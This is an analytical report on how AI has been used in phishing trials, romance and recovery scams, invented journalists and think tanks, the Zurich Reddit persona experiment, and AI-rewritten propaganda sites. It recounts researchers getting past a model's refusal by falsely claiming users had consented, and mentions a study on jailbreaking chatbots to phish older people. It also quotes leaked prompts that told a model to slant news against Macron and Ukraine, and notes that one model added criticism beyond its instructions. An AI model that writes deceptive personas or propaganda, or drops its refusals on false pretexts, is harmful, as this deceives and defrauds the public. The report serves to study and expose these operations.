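Estimating how much money these networks took is much harder. The fake dating agency's records suggest that it targeted hundreds of people at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. OpenAI considers how scammers reach people, such as through the targeted ads, an important factor in whether a scam succeeds, however much AI they use.

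### Phishing trials

Researchers can test phishing emails on people far more easily than a month-long romance scam, because a phishing email can succeed with a single click. Most recent trials concern spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to the recipient.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people, mostly students, into four groups, sent each group a different kind of email, and counted who clicked a link. In the group sent an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts and also for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself. It was 56% when a person could correct the system's work. The results appear in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) and in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear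 Phishing* (2026).

With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be from about 35% to 71%, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference between the AI and the experts. The comparison also favoured the AI, which tailored each email to one person's work, while the experts wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group. Participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which probably made them more likely to click than people who had not.

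*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier trial by Heiding's group with 112 people, found a clear human lead. GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, while emails people wrote using an expert method drew 69% to 79%. AI-written emails had caught up by the later trial, within a year. Models certainly improved in that time, but the click rate for human-written emails also fell by at least 15 percentage points, so the emails and participants evidently differed as well.

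In a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A person again did much better than AI, with 24.2% of recipients clicking on emails that a senior researcher had personalised by hand and 10.0% clicking on AI-personalised ones. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them.

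This trial used a set of fairly small open models running on a single graphics card, whereas the 2024 trial used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models available. This trial also gave the human author a fairer chance, with seven minutes to research and write to each person. Neither trial compared a leading model of late 2026 with a skilled human who tailors every email.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but that probably overstates the effect. They could personalise emails only for staff with information about them online, and most of the generic emails went to staff without any. People with an online presence seem to click more in general. As a check, about 600 of them received generic emails, and roughly 7% clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. The click rate for personalised emails was about one and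 a half to two times as high as these rates.

AI's cost advantage is much clearer. Its personalised emails cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click, while the human author spent nearly half an hour of skilled work per click.

More information about a target did not always help the AI. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate for everyone else, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles into vaguer messages. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written from increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. Each added level of detail raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing,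 so their answers are weak evidence of how they would treat real emails on a busy morning.

Heiding also worked with the news agency Reuters to test AI-written emails on older people, who are frequent targets of fraud. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 108 older volunteers each received one to three emails, and 12 of them clicked on at least one. The test used nine emails from five chatbots, according to the Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2025). It included no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can work on older people but doesn't show whether they work better than human-written ones. The results also can't be used to rank the chatbots, because each one's score depended on a few particular emails.

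Filters had mixed success at catching phishing emails. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. (For the trial itself, they had set the filter to let everything through.) In the 2024 trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. But there were only 18 legitimate emails, and a filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails, which is too many for an ordinary inbox, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 18.

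### How much of the money involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most recent official American figures. People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. About 22,000 of the million complaints mentioned AI, and those complaints accounted for $893 million of the losses.

| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
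|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (impersonating a colleague or supplier) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud, including fake job applicants | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
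| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Fake lawyers of the kind OpenAI found are running recovery scams, which the FBI counts as a separate category within its cryptocurrency cases. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these scams, with losses of $1.4 billion, though that sum may include what victims had lost in the original scam.

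The $893 million figure is a poor guide to what generated text costs people. It also includes scams that used cloned voices and fake celebrity videos. It depends on victims noticing that AI was used, and someone who spent two months writing to a stranger has no way of knowing whether AI drafted the replies. The figure may also overcount, because some victims may blame AI for messages that a person typed.

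The FBI argues that many victims must not realise how much AI was involved, since investment losses exceeded $8 billion and only $632 million involved reported AI. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if most scammers used no AI. The compound interviews are better evidence. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which covers most romance-baiting, accounted for $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes it largely to Southeast Asian groups that use trafficked workers. If the 34 insiders who used ChatGPT every day are at all typical, AI helped write or translate messages used to steal a large part of that sum.

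It is still unclear how much of the money victims would have lost without AI. The workers mostly used ChatGPT to improve or translate messages in a scam that was already very profitable. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. They then took another three years to double. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but reported losses did not jump when it arrived.

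## Invented people and invented institutions

An invented journalist or programmer has to convince an editor or employer who, unlike the stranger a romance scammer targets in a private chat, has a professional reason to check. The check is often a web search for the name and a glance at earlier work and a profile photo, and the people who create these personas prepare for it.

### What makes a persona believable

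A credible expert has a record of jobs, posts and accounts that goes back some years. She also has a portfolio of work in her specialism and people who vouch for her, such as an editor who has published her.

A language model can supply almost all of a fake persona's apparent expertise and portfolio. It can write a competent column on sanctions or a sample of working code in whatever style the recipient prefers, along with a biography and CV. But it can't make an account older than it is, and endorsements have to come from someone else.

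That last requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because one success leads to others. Suppose an invented freelancer sends 60 pitches, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance. The chance that at least one editor accepts is about 95%, and a model can write all 60 covering letters for next to nothing. The published article then serves as both portfolio and endorsement, because the next editor finds it in a search and assumes that the first editor checked who wrote it.

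An operator can also impersonate a real person. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic made public in September 2026, in which an operator gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know they were talking to an impersonator.

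### Seven journalists from Iran

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed seven invented freelancers who wrote about war and human rights for small international outlets. They included Ervin B. Hoskins, Michael Harrison and Sophia Gonzalez. Most claimed to be American, and one, Noah Lamington, supposedly lived in New Zealand. OpenAI named the operation Bogus Bylines.

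The operators typed their instructions in Persian and hid their location with VPNs. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and an outlet's submission guidelines, and asked how well the draft met them. ChatGPT suggested revisions, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT wrote a covering email to the editor. It also wrote Harrison's professional biography, batches of social media comments in English and Persian, and internal reports on the work. People supplied the drafts, ran the supporting social media profiles and decided what to send where.

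Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, dates the earliest known article to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026. Articles appeared more often from March 2026, after Iran's war with the United States and Israel began. In all, OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

The *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly paper in Florida, printed a column by Hoskins about the consequences of the war. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, had received the column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with opinion pieces for years. Mina, drawing on the *Washington Post*'s reporting, recounts that Adlerstein thought the column thoughtful and suitable for his readers, and did not check the author because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice had not known that Hoskins was invented either.

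The deception could have been discovered. The platforms' own transparency information showed activity from Iran on the accounts of Hoskins, the supposed American. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

PeaceVoice responded by tightening its rules on AI-generated submissions, which seems to be the wrong remedy. An Iranian economist with imperfect English might use ChatGPT in the same way, to check a draft against the guidelines, tidy the prose and write a polite letter to the editor. Her column would read much like one by Hoskins. A strict rule about AI would exclude her but admit an invented author whose employers wrote the columns without it. A video call would more reliably distinguish a real author from an invented one.

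It is unclear how many people the articles influenced. OpenAI put the operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, and one of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but a follower count doesn't show how many people read the articles. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The separate social media comments got hardly any response. OpenAI thought the operation resembled a commercial firm's work for a client, and such a client might be satisfied with a list of published links.

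### Mia Clark's employees

The same OpenAI report describes "Mia Clark", a false identity controlled by operators who seem to have been in Russia. As Clark, they ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. OpenAI called the operation Dark Clark and described it as the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

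Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America for the centre, paid their salaries and told them what to study. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them containing original research by these researchers. They apparently worked in good faith, without knowing that their employer was Russian. The deception concerned who was paying them, which a detector run on their articles could not have revealed.

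The operators used ChatGPT mainly for administrative work. They used it to translate and edit material, and to write reports to their superiors about wage scales and decisions on hiring and firing. Because of those reports, OpenAI believes the operators controlled the centre and were not just watching it or working for it.

They also used ChatGPT to forge evidence, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. In another, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

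In Peru, the operators posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators told their superiors that some schools had held the events and sent back photographs. They then placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media, accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism. OpenAI confirmed that the articles appeared and that a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to one. Whether the schools held the events is less certain, because that claim comes from the operators' own reports, and OpenAI found that some of these exaggerated successes or took credit for other people's.

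The same habit makes it harder to say who was behind the operation. The operators claimed credit for activities that investigators had linked to Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. These included an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But if the operators padded their reports, these claims are weak evidence that they did the work. They also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, which could mean they were its employees, admirers or rivals. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to Politology or to any government agency.

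OpenAI rated Dark Clark as Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. CyberScoop connects the high ratings of the Russian and Iranian operations with the fact-checks and official denials they provoked. A denial shows that officials thought a rumour had spread far enough to need an answer, but not how many people believed it. Most of what is known about the operation's reach concerns the forgeries and planted stories. The centre's research may have served mainly to make Mia Clark look important.

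People ran Hoskins and Clark and used a model for some of the writing, so news headlines about "AI journalists" in these cases overstated the software's role. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the steps easier.

### The International Burke Institute

The operators behind the International Burke Institute invented hardly anyone and relied on the reputations of real scholars. When OpenAI investigated in the summer of 2026, the institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, notes that it also listed Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, who had both died before the institute was founded. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor who was also listed, told the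 reporter that she had no connection with the institute. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the list included at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

The site built its portfolio by copying. OpenAI sampled 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied. Some press accounts say all 34 were credited to the wrong authors, but only some carried a false name. Aaronson's article, for example, appeared under her own. After the site was exposed, its managers changed the credit on one copied article from an unrelated food scientist to one of its real authors.

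The site's original contribution was a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, with critical reports on countries such as France and Germany.

OpenAI says its models wrote neither the articles nor the country reports, though another company's may have. The summary at the head of the Council on Foreign Relations article therefore overstates ChatGPT's role when it describes the operators using the program to build the institute. Some of the text seems to be by a Slavic speaker using machine translation. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light.

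The operators used ChatGPT for publicity. It wrote posts promoting the institute on five platforms and replies to real users of the newsletter site Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel. One operator had it write German posts attacking Ukraine and the German government for a Telegram channel called *Lahme Ente* ("lame duck"). Another had it design logos for a dozen channels aimed at readers in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. Meta, which removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic research sites.

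Few people seem to have noticed the operation. Its posts typically got few views, and its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

After the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported on OpenAI's findings, the institute issued a statement maintaining that it was a legitimate think tank. It argued that when third parties cite its publications or use its name, this does not amount to "evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". That is right as a matter of logic, since anyone can promote a think tank without its knowledge. OpenAI concedes that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and that it could not establish how they were connected with the operators in Russia.

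But the argument addresses only the link to the ChatGPT accounts. It doesn't explain the copied articles or the scholars listed without their consent, which anyone can verify without OpenAI's help. The institute also didn't respond to UNICEF's denial that it was a partner. Nobody signed the statement, and the website names no founder or leader.

A fake institution may not need human readers. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a supposed American think tank created by a marketing firm working for the Israeli government. The firm published more than 100 anonymous reports under the institute's name in little over a week, apparently so that search engines and AI assistants would pick them up. A chatbot that collects web pages might not look for a staff list, which a scholar would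 do before deciding whether to cite the institute.

### Freelancers and job applicants who do not exist

Some invented people seem to want only a fee or a wage. In 2025 a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, who had just launched a newsletter named *Dispatch*, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secret training ground for death investigators. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* reports that this was exactly the sort of story Furedi was looking for, but that he became suspicious when he tried to find out more about the town, which does not exist.

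*Wired* had already published her article about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft, and *Business Insider* had run personal essays under her name. The trade publication *Press Gazette* investigated after Furedi raised the alarm, and several outlets took her work down in August 2025.

*Wired*'s editors were frank about their mistake. They became suspicious when Blanchard could not provide the details their payment system required and asked for PayPal or a cheque. They then ran the article through two detectors, and both judged that a person had probably written it. The article had not been through *Wired*'s usual fact-checking, which would have meant contacting the people it quoted. The payment problem exposed her when the detectors did not, because a language model can't give an invented writer a bank account in her own name.

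Fake job applicants who need a local address can hire someone who has one. American prosecutors have described for years how North Korea places programmers in remote jobs at Western companies under false or stolen identities to earn money for the state. The company posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. An accomplice in the United States receives it, keeps it switched on and lets the real worker control it from abroad.

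In June 2025 OpenAI reported on accounts that followed this pattern. The operators used ChatGPT to generate CVs automatically, each tailored to a job advertisement and an invented applicant's profile, and to recruit people to host the laptops. Two months later Anthropic described North Korean workers who held technical jobs yet seemed unable to write code or professional English without Claude. They relied on it for their CVs and then, every working day, for the expertise their jobs required.

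The scheme didn't depend on language models, though. Christina Chapman's part in it began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. She hosted laptops at her home in Arizona, and her part of the scheme placed workers at more than 300 companies and brought in over 17 million dollars. In July 2025 an American court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. AI probably changed who can do the job. Employers who respond by distrusting polished CVs will mostly turn away ordinary applicants, many of whom also use a chatbot to improve theirs.

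### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran one of the best-known tests of fake personas on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The team used its accounts to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models and never told the people it was testing. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards.

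The models invented personal histories to support their arguments. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

On this forum, users award a mark called a delta to a comment that has changed their view, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. They reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The comparison is loose because the team did not randomly assign human and AI comments to the same posts, and a false claim to have lived through something may have persuaded people more than the argument did. The result also shows how willing users were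 to grant a delta on a forum where they had come to be challenged, which is quite different from changing how they vote. It does suggest that the personas passed as real people, and the forum's regulars did not expose them over the four months.

The researchers defended the deception by arguing that people behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI, and that the public needs to know what malicious users could do. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful.

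The moderators objected mainly that users had not consented. Users had come to the forum to argue with people, and some had discussed painful experiences with a program posing as someone who shared them. The team had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so that it would not refuse. The deception was not clearly necessary. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum without deceiving anyone, by generating replies and having paid evaluators rate them instead of posting them, though this is a weaker test of real persuasion.

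The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and the team decided not to publish.

The loss of trust is harder to undo. A regular reader who learns that a model wrote a moving account of abuse has some reason to doubt the next account, even though it may well be true.

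### Personas run by software

In the Zurich experiment, people still read each comment before it went out. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of steps without instructions at each one, can post without that check. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used such agents to run networks of fake accounts. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the findings from ChinaTechNews, the operators deployed hundreds of agents built on Chinese models that anyone can download. The agents opened accounts on platforms including Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, wrote posts and coordinated with one another.

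American officials and security researchers described the Iranian and Chinese campaigns as state-backed. Iran's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026, though that number may count some people more than once and may include other fake accounts. Officials gave fewer details about the Chinese effort, which they described as an experiment with the same method.

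Private companies ran the two Israeli campaigns. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It used a DeepSeek model to control thousands of accounts that joined conversations about Israel's coming election. Its co-founder Maor Sellek called this a safety experiment to show how people could abuse poorly protected models, and accepted that the company should have told the platforms. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts. As in Zurich, the users who talked to these accounts had not agreed to take part.

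OpenAI could describe Hoskins and Clark in detail because the operators had typed their plans into its product. An operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers leaves no such record with the developer, so investigators have to work from the accounts' behaviour. The best-documented personas are therefore those whose makers used a monitored service, and they may not be typical.

Operators occasionally leave evidence in public view. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from Michael Chen, who said he was a reporter for a news site called *The Wire by Acutus*. Chen offered only written questions, and they were loaded. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a group critical of OpenAI. Johnston reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the site's code, which every visitor's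 browser downloads, contained parts of an internal editing system. These included a button for generating a story draft, a field of suggested questions for "the AI interviewer", and a place for interviews submitted by an agent.

The site had published 94 articles in under four months, and publicly accessible records showed that they got little human attention. An automated reviewer listed problems in each draft, and whoever ran the site typically dealt with the whole list in 44 seconds and published ten seconds later. The reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the articles was still that they needed revision. A detector flagged nearly all the articles as wholly or partly generated, but the site's code is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's writing style.

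Real people answered the questions, including Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with what he believed was a group of independent journalists.

Johnston also claims that a political action committee friendly to OpenAI appeared to be paying for the site, but this is unproven. He notes that the president of a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, was behind two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site, and that its articles often favoured Novus's clients. One client is the consultancy Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded the committee, Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the committee's main funders. These connections make Novus a plausible suspect, but they do not show who paid for the site. Even Futurism's *Pressing Matter*, a sympathetic account, acknowledges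 that they are not conclusive. According to Obsolete, OpenAI has said that it has no corporate affiliation with the committee and has given it no funding or other support.

Whoever paid for the site got little in return. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that it had almost no readers and, as of August, had published nothing new since it was exposed.

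## Fake news sites and the traces their articles carry

On 3 October 2023 DC Weekly, a website posing as a right-leaning Washington news outlet, ran a short report on the real execution of a Florida man for a 1996 crime spree. The same day it ran the invented story about Ukraine's first lady and the Cartier jewellery. Reports of real events made the site look like a newspaper, which made the invented story easier to believe.

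### How an article reached DC Weekly

In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) worked out how the site produced its articles, largely from mistakes in the articles. The Florida report came from Fox News, which had published the same facts and photograph that day.

The operators apparently had a language model score Fox's articles for importance before choosing which to use. Three published articles ended with a note headed "Score Explanation". Each had scored 75, for reasons such as what it revealed about alleged abuses by the tax authorities, or the danger to a police officer. Outsiders can see only the articles that were published, so they can't tell what the pass mark was or how many articles failed.

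The model then rewrote the chosen article, usually in about 200 words with a tidy introduction and summary. The last line of the Florida report said it did not mention Fox News, "as per the given instructions". Prompt leaks in other articles described the slant. One, under a report on Hamas rockets, said the article portrayed Republicans positively and Democrats, President Biden and big corporations negatively. Dozens of articles about the war in Israel contained stray cynical remarks about pharmaceutical companies, so the operators seem to have attached much the same instructions to every story.

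The results were uneven. On the first day of large-scale rewriting, a weather report became "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee", and a feel-good piece about a 9/11 ceremony became an attack on hollow words. Linvill and Warren suggest that these mistakes may have led the operators to introduce the scoring. A month later, one article ended with a note that it was neutral and did not follow the biased preferences in the instructions.

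The Cartier story began on 30 September, when a YouTube account with no other posts uploaded a video of a supposed former Cartier intern showing a receipt for $1.1 million. A news site in Burkina Faso reported it two days later, and *The Nation* in Nigeria ran it as sponsored content. DC Weekly then published it under the name of Jessica Devlin, one of its 17 invented journalists, whose photograph showed the real author Judy Batalion. Italian reporters found that the "intern" was a student and salon manager living in St Petersburg.

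Linvill and Warren divide narrative laundering into placement (the video), layering (the African sites and the social media accounts that cited them) and integration, when sources the target audience trusts take up the story. The operators used DC Weekly, an apparently American source, for integration. At least eleven other false stories followed the same path between August and December 2023.

The planted stories therefore depended on staged videos, and the model mostly wrote the ordinary news around them. A reader who checked the Florida report against another outlet would have found it correct and might then have trusted the site more.

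### What changed when the site adopted AI

DC Weekly had published for more than two years before it began rewriting articles with AI, so researchers could compare the site before and after the change. For *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They could trace every story published before 20 September word for word to another website. The wording was new from that day, and one of the first rewritten articles included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

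After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before, which would have exaggerated the increase, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before the drop. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis and found a significant jump at the date of the switch. That result is less convincing because this kind of analysis relies heavily on the weeks just before the date, when output was low. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may also have gained staff or money at the same time.

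The increase is more likely to have come from a larger supply of suitable articles than from cheaper writing. When DC Weekly copied articles word for word, it could use only those that already had the right slant, and it relied mainly on the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. A language model that could change the tone, translate and remove references to the source let it use Fox News and Russian-language state media too. The model didn't save money on writing, because DC Weekly had not been paying anyone to write. It had copied whole articles and automatically replaced the original site's name with its own, which costs even less than running a model. (The replacements sometimes went wrong, and one changed The Gateway Pundit's founder into "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft".)

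Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a greater diversity of topics. They used a statistical method that groups the words in a collection into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and the figure rises as the article divides more evenly among topics. The average was 0.29 before the switch and 0.45 after it.

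This average describes the mix of topics within a typical article, which can be quite different from the range of topics across the site. Suppose one site publishes 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, and another publishes 28 articles that are all half about crime and half about Ukraine. The first site covers far more topics, but its average entropy is 0, while the second site's is 0.69. To measure a site's range, researchers would have to combine the topic shares of all its articles before calculating the entropy, which gives 3.33 for the first site and 0.69 for the second.

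The leaked instructions suggest another reason for the higher average. A model that adds complaints about Biden, NATO and drug companies to unrelated news will put more topics into each article, even if the site as a whole covers the same range of topics. Wack and colleagues also fitted a separate set of 28 topics to each period, so the two averages are based on different sets of topics.

The site's subjects did change. A second program rated how strongly each article matched statements such as "The text mentions guns." Between June and October 2023, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October would have changed any news site's coverage that month, but the increases remained after Wack and colleagues adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The adjustment still can't separate the effect of AI from the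 effect of copying a different newsroom, since Fox may have published more crime reports than RT.

### The survey of DC Weekly's readers-to-be

To find out whether the rewritten articles were less convincing, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults. They kept the answers from 880 of the 892 people. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

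Reading articles from either period increased agreement with their claims, compared with not reading them. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site's credibility was almost the same in both periods, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). These figures make a true difference of more than about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale unlikely.

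The result is fairly precise for these 20 articles but less certain for the site as a whole, because the margin of error accounts for the choice of respondents but not the choice of articles. Another ten articles from each period might have done better or worse. The old sources also already wrote what the operators wanted about the war in Ukraine, so the survey doesn't test whether the model could turn a hurricane forecast into a convincing partisan article. The first day's headlines suggest that it sometimes couldn't.

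Credibility is probably the more useful of the two measures, since the operators needed a site that looked genuine more than they needed each routine article to change minds. They could publish far more rewritten text without any detectable loss of credibility. Other experiments test more directly whether AI-written propaganda persuades people, and they belong with the evidence on its reach.

### From one site to hundreds

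The BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and similar sites appeared within months. The security company Recorded Future (2024) describes several that imitated defunct American newspapers, with web addresses such as *chicagochron* and *nynewsdaily*, and calls the network CopyCop. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* reports that the network registered 120 new sites in three days in May 2024, but that few people shared its AI-generated articles on social media.

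Storm-1516 is the wider operation that invents and spreads the false stories, largely through CopyCop's sites. Bloomberg counted more than 190 of these stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Most accuse Western politicians of crimes such as corruption or election fraud. One used a fake BBC report to claim that a stolen Cézanne was hanging in President Zelensky's office. Fact-checkers at Correctiv found that the operation had used AI to help create more than 100 fake websites for a German audience, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*.

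Investigators agree that the operation is Russian but are less sure who runs it. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that it is a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the troll factory that Prigozhin owned. The US Treasury has sanctioned a different body, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing fabrications about candidates in the 2024 election. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, thinks this could mean the centre produces Storm-1516's material. An early registration record for DC Weekly listed its owner as "Mark Dugan", and the site shared a server address with websites belonging to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016.

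Recorded Future (2025) reported new evidence that the network had switched to uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, which it ran on its own computers instead of paying a Western AI company. Investigators therefore had only the published articles and the sites' infrastructure to work from.

### A checklist left in an article

The articles still contained plenty of evidence. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 sites that VIGINUM and Recorded Future had linked to the campaign. They compared these with 2,385 articles on similar subjects by journalists at the Ouest-France newspaper group. Both sets date from December 2024 to December 2025.

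One of the propaganda articles, about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, began with a ten-point checklist in which the model reported how it had followed its instructions. It had been told to extract the source article, rewrite it in French, make it different while keeping its essence and characters, and leave out any mention of other media. It also had to condemn President Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, speak well of Putin, and stress France's economic problems if the source mentioned them. The last instruction was not to write about anyone who wasn't in the original. The model wrote that the source didn't mention the French economy, but that it had added some criticism anyway.

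Icard and colleagues used another language model to search all the articles for prompt leaks. It flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, and found at least one leak on 50 of the 84 sites. Of the flagged articles, 115 contained comments on the instructions or the source, 81 had the writer claiming an identity, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience, and 42 contained unexplained English.

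Some of these groups are stronger evidence than others. A note that the original article does not mention Macron is very hard to explain unless a model wrote it. The claim of 30 years of experience is weaker evidence because a human writer can also make it, and most of those 81 articles came from a single site. One example of stray English is a line inviting readers to subscribe and receive the latest posts by email. WordPress blogs commonly show the same line in their sign-up boxes, so it may have come from the site's software.

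The figure of 50 sites is especially sensitive to mistakes because one flagged article is enough to count a site. Nobody checked the model that searched the articles against human judgements, and Icard and colleagues describe their counts as approximate. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of articles, a site with 31 articles, about the average, would have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm, and up to about 40 of the 84 sites could be counted by mistake. The 115 comments on instructions are therefore better evidence for the conclusion than the number of sites.

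The checklist came from one article, but Icard and colleagues looked for its effects across the whole collection.

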